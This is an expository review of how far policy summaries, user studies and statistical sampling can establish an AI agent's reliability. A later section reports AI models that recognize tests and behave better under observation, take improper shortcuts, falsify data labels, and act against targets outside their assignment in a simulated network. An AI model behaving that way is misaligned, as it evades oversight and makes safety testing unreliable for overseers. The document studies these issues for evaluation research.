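Each person answered ten questions, but one false belief about the agent might lead someone to get all ten wrong, so it is safer to count each person as a single guess. Ten people guessing at random would all be wrong (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%, of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the result with random clips. The result with critical states is less clear. A score of 15% is like one or two people out of ten being right, and guessers would do that badly about 30% of the time.

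Viewers who answered wrongly probably believed the agent would reach the goal. They had watched it do so from the top-left room, and one of the wrong videos showed it reaching the goal. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. But they report only how often people were right, so we don't know how many chose the video in which the agent succeeds.

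It's also unclear whether the clips caused this belief. No group answered the questions without seeing clips, and people who knew only that someone had trained the agent to reach a goal might also have expected it to succeed. If so, the clips failed to correct a belief that viewers already had.

The score also depends on the choice of agent. Frost and colleagues picked a test room where their agent fails. If the agent had learned to reach the goal from every room, viewers with the same optimistic assumption would have been right nearly every time. We therefore can't infer from the 4% how often that assumption is wrong in general.

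The counterfactual group's 36% is hardly better than guessing among the three videos. Viewers who had learned from those clips only that the agent usually fails outside the top-left room could have ruled out the successful video and guessed between the other two, which would give 50%. Many viewers seem to have missed even this pattern, although the clips showed it.

The prediction task is harder to interpret. It used two agents, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and one that succeeded only from the bottom-right room, and asked about all four rooms. Suppose the questions were spread evenly. Viewers who expected each agent to do everywhere what it did from the top left would be right about one room in four for the first agent and three in four for the second, or 50% overall. The viewers of random clips scored 63%, so they can't all have extrapolated that simply. But always answering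 "it will fail" would have scored 75%, more than any of the three groups did.

The participants were online workers who probably had little experience with such agents and little time to study the clips. Frost and colleagues suggest testing the method on developers and in more complex environments. In *Explaining robot policies* (2021), Watkins, Huang and colleagues later concluded that states a robot doesn't visit naturally are more informative when conditions change. The teams behind the four-room study and the work on critical states wrote that article together, so it isn't independent confirmation.

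Solomon and colleagues found similar optimism about agents that people had corrected themselves. They told participants before each comparison that an update could make the agent better or worse, but people still tended to assume that their corrections had helped. The clips may have encouraged this, because the system picked each new policy for agreeing with the person's corrections, and that policy was likely to look good on the board where the person had made them. People were less likely to assume their corrections had helped when they compared the two policies on the board where the scores differed most.

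### Matching scenes or inferring goals

Lage and colleagues asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in states that their summary left out, in the same environment. One agent prescribed either, both or neither of two HIV drugs based on six simulated blood measurements. Another moved over a grid of colored tiles, where each color had its own reward. Half the participants saw a summary designed for viewers who imitate, matching each situation to a similar example, and half saw one designed for viewers who infer the agent's goal. Each participant then predicted nine actions.

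| Task | Summary built for imitation | Summary built for goal inference | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Colored grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78% said they had looked for similar blood results, and only one person described working out what a treatment was for. In the grid, 27% described inferring a goal, such as reaching blue squares, and 15% described looking for similar examples. The other answers were too vague to classify.

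The choice of summary mattered in the HIV task, but perhaps not only because the summaries were built for different methods. The imitation summary showed 12 separate states, while the other showed runs of three consecutive states, which probably resembled one another. Viewers of the imitation summary may therefore have had more varied examples to compare.

In the grid, people who described inferring a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described matching. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and nobody assigned them a method. People who could explain the agent's goal clearly may also have paid more attention.

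In simulations, a summary built for the wrong kind of viewer can reduce accuracy much more. On the grid questions that people answered, simulated viewers got at least 78% right with the summary built for their method and at most 22% with the summary built for the other method. Human viewers scored in between. Some of them explained the agent's moves by its position on the board, although they had been told it responded only to color. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* that some summaries worked fairly well for both kinds of viewer in simulations of Pacman and HIV treatment, but none did in the grid.

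A summary can also account for what its viewer already believes. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) chose demonstrations that would differ strongly from what a person expected the robot to do. People then predicted the robot's behavior in environments they hadn't seen. These demonstrations improved predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones.

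Inferring what the agent wants worked better in the colored grid, but it could easily fail in the four rooms. If a viewer infers that the agent wants to reach the goal, she has a prediction for every room, and it is usually wrong. Someone who looks for similar scenes instead would find none in the ordinary clips and might notice that she doesn't know what will happen in the test room.

### Missing scenes

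Viewers could avoid being misled by noticing which situations a summary leaves out. Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 people and a Pong player. One group only read that the player wins 95% of the time. The other five groups each saw a small set of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, and another left out the states in which the paddle must move up immediately. Two sets included a state that the player wrongly treated as critical, and one showed a wrong move. Participants rated their trust in the player and said whether they would take over in six situations.

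Compared with the correct set, the set with the missing states didn't significantly lower people's trust in the player, their willingness to use it, or their confidence that it could manage without help. The wrong move lowered all three sharply. Huang and colleagues suggest that because Pong is so simple, people assumed the player could handle the missing situation too.

Viewers may have noticed the gap to some extent. People who saw a set with missing or wrongly included states tended to take over more often in the two truly critical situations, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. With only about 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. Almost half of those who saw the correct set ignored the clips and took over in situations the player had just handled well.

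Huang and colleagues showed 60 people two trained driving agents. One crashed about once every 700 steps and the other about once every 640, and the worse driver failed in some simple traffic situations the better one could handle. A third of the participants saw ten critical states from each agent, a third saw randomly chosen states, and a third watched each agent drive for a minute. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take over in nine situations, seven of them critical.

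People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse driver than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. Critical states can therefore help people tell two similar agents apart, including in situations they weren't shown. The worse driver's summary also contained visible clues, since at least two of its states showed it treating harmless situations as critical.

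But people who saw critical states were also less inclined to take over in general, even from the worse driver. The averages don't show whether they held back when that driver could handle the situation or when it would crash. All the situations came from the simulator in which the agents had trained, so the result doesn't measure how well viewers would do on unfamiliar roads.

### Accurate clips and false explanations

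In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's moves in several Atari games. For one type of agent, they added pixels at the top of the screen that showed which move the expert favored, so the agent could use those pixels instead of learning to play. For a control agent, the pixels were random. Both types scored at least as well as humans on average, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

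They then showed 31 students a video of each type of agent playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 15 students chose the one with the hints, 11 chose the control, and 5 couldn't tell. That split is close enough to even that the students may have been guessing. The students were more clearly wrong about how the agent with the hints played, since 21 of the 31 thought it mainly used the ball.

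The students didn't have to predict what would happen without the hints. But someone who thinks an agent follows the ball will expect it to keep playing if the hint pixels disappear, whereas an agent that relies only on the hints would play badly.

The same students then watched the videos again with a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the screen where blurring the image most changes the agent's choice. This time 21 said that the agent with the hints used the hint pixels, and 18 chose the control as more robust. No group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the hints, but researchers usually don't know it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed 46 claims researchers had drawn from saliency maps of game-playing agents and found more direct experimental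 evidence for only three.

Viewers can also draw false conclusions by combining accurate clips. Suppose two rescue robots each search the north wing of a building first in 60% of runs. A summary that shows each robot's most common route will show both going north. But they may both go north in only 20% of runs, with only one going north in the other 80%. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) suggests that such summaries may mislead people about how agents work together. In its study, 20 people answered questions about coordination more accurately with a summary designed to show it.

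### Choosing the better agent

The best-supported benefit of policy summaries is helping people compare agents. Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on 40 people, then HIGHLIGHTS and its diversity variant on another 48. Participants watched clips of two Pacman players without seeing the score, and earned ten cents each time they chose the better player. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clips were significantly better than random clips for only one of the three pairs of players. In the second, they were better for all three, and the odds of a correct choice were about three times as high overall.

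Participants also saw clips of the beginning of the game, which made the strongest player look reckless. The clips left out one of its main skills, which was to lure ghosts close, eat a power pellet and then eat the ghosts. Participants apparently expected the rest of the game to be like the beginning, so they misjudged behavior they had not seen even though the game had not changed.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, repeated the comparison with 133 people and agents based on deep neural networks. Ofra Amir took part in both studies, so this wasn't a fully independent replication. The new agents could choose among nine moves, some of which had the same effect in many states. The agents had rarely tried certain moves, which made their lowest Q-values unreliable. Huber and colleagues therefore scored states by the gap between the two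 highest Q-values, and also used a diversity rule. Viewers of these summaries got an average of 2.1 out of three comparisons right, while viewers of randomly sampled clips got 1.63, barely more than the 1.5 expected from guessing.

They also tested whether viewers could recognize what an agent was trying to do. One agent was rewarded with the usual game points, one was rewarded only for power pellets, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Viewers selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones. Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS-style summaries averaged 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for viewers of random clips. Adding saliency maps did not significantly change performance on either task.

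The researchers based the correct answers largely on the reward used in training. If an agent had learned a proxy goal that produced the same play, viewers could have scored well by naming the intended goal. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet establish how such agents truly reason. According to their saliency maps, the agents relied mostly on the area right around Pacman, which viewers without the maps seldom mentioned.

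Ofra Amir also co-wrote three later studies that gave viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries other tasks. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested whether viewers could tell what an agent prioritizes in Pacman and on a simulated highway. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), viewers had to match a summary to the right agent, and in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, they looked for the event that triggers a planted fault. People can do all three tasks with good information about recorded behavior, without predicting what an agent will do when its surroundings change.

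### Confidence and accuracy

A viewer who is wrong but unsure may still check before relying on an agent, so Amir and Amir asked participants to rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, people chose much better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but were no more confident. When people compared the strongest and weakest players, the diversity variant made them more confident than basic HIGHLIGHTS did, but not significantly more accurate.

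Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. But confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. For the two easier pairs of players, people were less accurate and less confident with clips of the beginning of the game than with HIGHLIGHTS clips.

Huber and colleagues found only small differences in confidence between their groups. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-style summaries without saliency maps were slightly more confident when judging what mattered to each agent, and they were also more accurate. But they gave the most answers without a proper justification. The researchers hadn't set out to test this, and it didn't recur when people compared agents.

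Lee and colleagues found a closer relationship between confidence and performance when they varied the difficulty of the predictions instead of the kind of summary. Their measure of difficulty correlated well with both. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Pacman results, because people may be able to recognize a hard question without recognizing that the clips they watched are poor evidence.

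The question about the new starting room in Frost and colleagues' study may have seemed easy. The room looks much like the others and the task is the same, so viewers have no sign that the agent will fail there. Frost and colleagues report no confidence ratings, so we can't tell whether the people who scored 4% had any doubts.

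## What can a set of examples establish about reliability and safety?

One clip of a car hitting a cyclist refutes the claim that it never hits cyclists. However sure a viewer feels, no number of clips in which the car brakes in time can prove that claim, because it may hit the next cyclist. Proof would require checking every situation the car could meet. A clip of the car braking in time does prove that it can brake for a cyclist in at least one situation.

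A refutation applies only to the agent in the clip. If the developers retrain the car after the collision, the old clip can't show whether the new version has the same fault.

For most decisions, people need a claim between "never" and "at least once", such as "the car crashes in fewer than 1% of its trips". Examples can support such a claim only under certain conditions.

### Counting clean trips

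Suppose the car fails in a share p of its trips, and a developer picks n trips at random. If the trips are independent, the chance that none of them contains a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which that chance is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a sample of n examples contains no failures, we can calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than this bound, fewer than 5% of samples of size n would be free of failures. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

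| Random trips, none with a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a clean sample if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Five clean trips are compatible with a car that fails on almost half its trips. Three hundred are much better evidence, but they can't distinguish a car that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 trips, because the second car would also complete 300 clean trips 97% of the time.

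The probability that the failure rate is below the bound also depends on what the viewer believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. If she considered every failure rate equally likely before she watched five trips without a failure, she should put the chance that the next trip fails at 1 in 7, but much lower if she knew that similar cars rarely fail.

What counts as one example also matters. Five clips from the same drive share weather and traffic, so they provide less evidence than clips from five drives. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent played the same game every time, so 300 recordings of it would amount to a single example. With short clips, a low failure rate per clip can still mean a high rate per trip. Suppose 300 random ten-second clips contain no failure, which limits the rate to 1% per clip. If a trip lasts as long as 100 clips and each carries an independent 1% risk,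 63% of trips will include a failure.

To use the bound as a forecast, a viewer has to assume that the examples are a random sample of the recordings, that people will use the agent in conditions similar to those recorded, and that the agent acts the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

### Clips that nobody drew at random

A summary selected for importance or diversity isn't a random sample. Suppose 30 of 300 recorded trips include a failure, a rate of 10%. Five trips drawn at random would all be without a failure about 59% of the time. If the clips are chosen using the car's own value estimates, and those estimates don't reflect the danger in any of the 30 cases, the summary will always show no failures. A developer who picks the five worst outcomes will show five failures. A viewer who mistook those five for a random sample would apply the same formula in reverse and conclude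 that the car fails in at least 55% of its trips.

One could correct for a diversity rule by sorting the recordings into kinds of situation, drawing clips at random within each kind, and weighting each kind by how often it occurs. But one clean clip of each kind is far too few, because with n = 1 the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate for that kind of situation.

Reporting on the whole pool helps more. If someone has checked all 300 randomly recorded trips and found no failures, the 1% bound holds whichever five clips the viewer sees, because n in the formula is the number of trips checked. A sentence reporting that result beside the clips can therefore be stronger statistical evidence than the clips themselves.

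The report has to cover every batch of recordings, though. A car that fails on 5% of its trips has about an 8% chance of completing 50 trips without a failure. A developer who records 20 batches of 50 trips has an 80% chance of getting at least one batch without a failure, and could present that batch alone and truthfully say it contained none.

### Use that differs from the recordings

A random sample of trips on dry roads limits the failure rate on dry roads. To carry the limit over to other conditions, one needs a measure of how different they are. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. A failure is one such event, so if the agent itself stays the same,

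failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the recordings + total variation distance

With a recorded failure rate of 1% and a distance of 0.3 between the recorded trips and the trips in use, the failure rate in use could be as high as 31%. The distance would be 0.3 if 30% of trips in use were in snow, the recordings had no snow, and the other 70% of trips matched the recordings. If the car crashed on every snowy trip, its failure rate would be 0.7 × 1% + 30%, or 30.7%, just below the 31% bound. The recordings are also compatible with the car driving as well in snow as on dry roads, in which case the rate would stay at 1%.

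Developers seldom know the distance, and they need data from actual use to estimate it. The distance also depends on how finely they describe a trip. If every real road has some detail that the simulator never produces, such as the exact texture of worn asphalt, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. To get a smaller distance, developers have to describe trips by a few features, such as weather and traffic, and assume that the car's failures depend on nothing else. That assumption is risky for a system like the robot arm whose success rate fell sharply when researchers moved the camera.

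Developers who know how common each condition will be can often estimate the failure rate better by *reweighting* the recorded trips. Suppose 1,000 recorded trips include 900 by day, with 9 failures, and 100 at night, with 8 failures. The recorded failure rate is 1.7%. If half of all trips in use will be at night, each night trip should count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each day trip 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The reweighted failure rate is 4.5%. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the general bound would be 1.7% + 40% = 41.7%.

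Reweighting requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of situation that occurs in use must also occur in the recordings. Snow made up 30% of trips in use but none of the recordings, so there is no snowy trip to reweight. Very thin overlap is nearly as bad. If only one of the 1,000 recorded trips had been at night, it would count as 500 trips, because half the trips in use were at night. The estimated failure rate at night would then be either 0% or 100%, depending on how that one trip went.

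### Agents that recognize a test

Nothing in a maze agent's input marks a run as a test, except whatever is unusual about the maze. A language model agent reads instructions, files and messages, which may reveal that the situation was made up. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to recognize that a situation is a test. It undermines test results only if it changes what the model does, so cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) distinguishes it from *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

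Suppose a model passes all 300 tests but recognized half of them as tests and was careful for that reason. Only the other 150 are evidence about its ordinary behavior, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. This assumes that the model was no more likely to recognize the tests it would otherwise have failed. If it recognized every test, the bound would be 100%, because no test would show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

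*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives early evidence that telling a model its behavior is being measured can change that behavior. In a task that offered an improper shortcut, Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Ten transcripts would show no shortcuts 48% of the time at a 7% rate, but less than 2% of the time at a 34% rate. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

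In Anthropic's own audit of a related model, Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high on evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A high score meant a judge had connected internal signs of awareness to a choice the model made. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behavior. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

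OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes an unusually large sample for applying the zero-failure bound. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final turn of each while another model simulated the software tools. An automated monitor then graded misbehavior from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, which covers acts such as deleting stored data without asking, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received a 4, the grade for misbehavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. With no grade-4 cases in 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on their rate is about 1 in 18,000.

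That bound assumes a random sample, but OpenAI could use only tasks whose files and conversation it could reconstruct, so the sample isn't fully random. OpenAI also warns that its internal use differs from its customers' use. The bound covers only behavior the monitor catches, so if the monitor misses half of all grade 4 behavior, the bound doubles to 1 in 9,000.

Astra's written reasoning also showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so the simulation may not account for the whole difference. In a separate check, a model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe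 flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but weaker evidence of how often Astra misbehaves in real use, because a model may recognize a test without writing so. OpenAI notes elsewhere that such reasoning may not stay readable throughout training.

Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, found evaluation awareness in 41% or 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because evaluation awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days.

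A model's awareness that it might be in a simulation can also weaken evidence of failure. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network. When its instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took harmful actions against targets outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. The runs show that Astra sometimes takes such actions in a simulation, but whether they also show that it would do so on real networks depends on why it took them.

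In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and performed about as well on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores are a bad sign if the tests are becoming more misleading. He also expects future versions to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. That is an extrapolation, and even a model that always recognized a test might behave the same in use, but clean test transcripts alone would not show whether it did.

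### One in a million

Even if all three premises hold, a sample small enough for people to read will probably miss very rare behavior. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous in one of every million conversations. Someone who reads 1,000 random transcripts has about a 0.1% chance of finding a case, even though a billion conversations would include about 1,000 of them.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million transcripts with no failures. At a minute per transcript and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 25 years to read them. The result would still allow up to 1,000 failures in the next billion conversations.

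These numbers are realistic for current systems. Safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while people send language models billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety training as pushing undesirable replies into the tails of a model's output, where testers are unlikely to see them but the public eventually will.

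A single reply per question can hide much of what a model might say. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small language models trained to refuse them. They first took one reply per request, always choosing the model's most likely next word, and then randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
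|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge classified the replies as harmful or harmless, and with this many replies, even rare mistakes can distort the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as dangerous even if the model never gave a harmful reply. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made this error less often, at least on that model's replies, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the rise for the Llama models.

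The wording of a request also affected the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of the 25 rephrasings. Someone who tested only the original wording could have asked thousands of times without seeing a harmful reply.

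### Measuring what sampling would miss

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues estimated the same probabilities by reweighting. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered version gives a particular harmful reply one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful reply. The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling and needed a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

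Overlap is again essential, because the altered version must be able to give any reply the original might give. Researchers can guarantee this by mixing some of the original model's word choices into the altered version, but they can't guarantee overlap for snowy conditions when a set of recordings contains no snow.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probability of even rarer outputs, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If one output in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of those reaches the next, an event six stages in has a probability of one in a million. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that still works when a method returns zero. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of zero for something that can happen is infinitely wrong.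 A viewer who estimates the failure rate by counting failures in a summary that shows none would also arrive at zero.

### Forecasting from a small test

These methods measure the risk of a query that somebody has already written. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the risk of the worst query among many that nobody has tested yet. They start from each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random reply to it shows the behavior in question. A thousand clean replies don't reveal these probabilities, which may range from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. The highest probabilities show how fast the risk grows as the number of queries increases.

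Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^−6. This tenfold step in rarity multiplies the exponent by 3/4. If each further tenfold step does the same, as in the simplest forecast, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−4.5, or 1 in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400.

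The actual method gives each query with elicitation probability p the score ψ = −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score becomes a straight line at high scores. For the score that one query in n exceeds,

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

They tested this with queries that asked Anthropic's Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less work than judging many full replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They report that this fell to 72% across all test sizes and models. The average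 error was still 1.7 powers of ten, so some misses must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under various instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on the questions where a developer needs a forecast, those where no instruction in the test had raised the probability above 0.5.

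These results are useful because counting failures gives only an upper bound here. But the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model, and that people may start using it in new ways. The forecast also rests on ten queries, so it can change considerably with the choice of test set.

Angell and colleagues improved on one part of this by estimating the chance of any harmful reply rather than the chance of one fixed sentence. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rephrased requests to a test set and used it to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the task was fairly easy because each request had 25 versions, so nearly every remaining query was a rewording of one in the test set. The remaining group was also only about twice as large as the test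 set.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts across no more than three orders of magnitude, because going further would have required millions of queries. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in use spans six orders of magnitude. A straight-line forecast may hold that far for a behavior that gradually becomes more likely as queries become more provocative. It would miss a behavior that almost never appears unless a query contains a particular phrase, if none of the 1,000 test queries contained that phrase.

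## Which other evidence can fill the gaps a summary leaves?

Someone who searches for a phrase that triggers a fault is more likely to find it than someone who tests a thousand random queries. Researchers have built tools for this kind of search in games and driving simulators too. Some find recorded scenes that a summary left out, some create situations that nobody has recorded, and some examine the agent's network directly.

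### Requesting clips

A passenger who worries about cyclists wants to see how the car behaves around them, even if the car's Q-values give those moments little importance. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets users request clips by their properties. The user picks from menus how the clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, she can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and searches recorded runs for stretches that match. On a simulated highway, the menus allow 30,000 different requests.

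To test ASQ-IT, Amitai and colleagues gave 13 graduate students a driving agent with a planted fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash into other cars. The students watched two clips that showed the fault and guessed what triggered it. Eight of them then checked their guesses with ASQ-IT, and the other five used a list of 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had ranked by importance. Students got 3 points for the exact trigger and 1 point for a partly correct answer. In the first round, they could name several possible triggers and got 2 points if the right one was among them.

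| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| People who revised their first hypotheses | 6 | 1 |
| Mean number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The difference in final scores could easily be chance. If the tools were equally good and five of the 13 students found the trigger, at least four of those five would be in the larger group about 32% of the time. Chance would produce the difference in how many people revised their hypotheses less often, about 9% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group also made better first guesses, and Amitai and colleagues can't tell whether the tools contributed to that. Part of this group's later decline comes from the scoring, because three members had 2 points for listing the right trigger among others,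 and a final answer could earn only 3, 1 or 0.

How the students worked is more informative than their scores. One ASQ-IT user suspected that lane 2 alone was the trigger, asked for clips in lane 2, and quickly saw that it wasn't. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to hope that a suitable clip would turn up, because HIGHLIGHTS ranks clips by importance, whatever guess the viewer wants to test. Three of the five abandoned the right answer for a vaguer one. One of them said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help, because they needed clips that could refute their guess.

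Requesting clips solves the problem of the overlooked cyclist as long as a cyclist appears somewhere in the recordings. Requests can't return clips of a snowy road if nobody recorded one. An empty result is also ambiguous. If the passenger asks for clips that start behind a cyclist and end in a collision and gets none, the car may be safe around cyclists or may never have encountered one. She can find out which by asking for all clips that start behind a cyclist.

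The menus also contain only the features an expert thought to include. When Amitai and colleagues asked participants in a separate study what else they would like to see, many mentioned obstacles on the road, merging lanes and emergency vehicles. Such requests were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to express in the system.

### Generating situations nobody recorded

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal created new situations with a generative model, a network that learns to produce images like its training images. They trained it on 10,000 frames from an agent's play. The model compresses each frame into 100 numbers and reconstructs the frame from them, so changing the numbers produces frames that are not in the recordings.

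The researchers then choose a property, such as a large gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values or a low value even for its best action. A program adjusts the 100 numbers step by step until the frame has that property, while keeping them close to values typical of real frames.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames in which the agent assigned that action a high value. Many of the frames showed the submarine almost out of oxygen. That makes sense for "up", but it happened for every other action too, which suggested that the agent hadn't learned when to surface. They then ran the agent and found that it died mostly from suffocation, not from collisions. They concede that someone could have found this flaw by going through the 10,000 recorded frames. Their method made the flaw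 quicker to find, but the gap it filled was in which frames a summary selects, since the recordings already contained the evidence.

Their driving experiment comes closer to filling a gap in coverage. They trained a car in a simulator where pedestrians crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 images of situations in which the car predicted little future reward. The images showed other cars and traffic lights but no person about to be hit, so the researchers suspected that the car didn't treat hitting people as serious. When they moved it to a simulation where pedestrians looked at their phones and walked into the road, it ran them over.

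The prediction was right, but the images were weak evidence for it, and only the test with distracted pedestrians established the fault. The generative model had presumably learned from recordings in which nobody stepped in front of a moving car, so it may have been unable to generate such a scene. In that case, a car that did avoid hitting people might have produced the same 16 images.

It's also unclear whether a generated situation could ever occur. Rupprecht and colleagues showed that their images were new, since 73% of them differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, but an impossible arrangement of cars would also pass that test. They also had agents play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. In Pong the agent scored 14 points either way, but in Q*bert its score fell from 64 to 31, so the model had lost or distorted something the agent needed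 to play well. Counterfactual trajectories avoid this problem because the agent reaches each unusual state by moving through the simulator.

Developers can still use a generated image as an idea for a test. If they can set up the same scene in a simulator, they can run the agent from there and see what happens. Otherwise, they have only the agent's reaction to the image.

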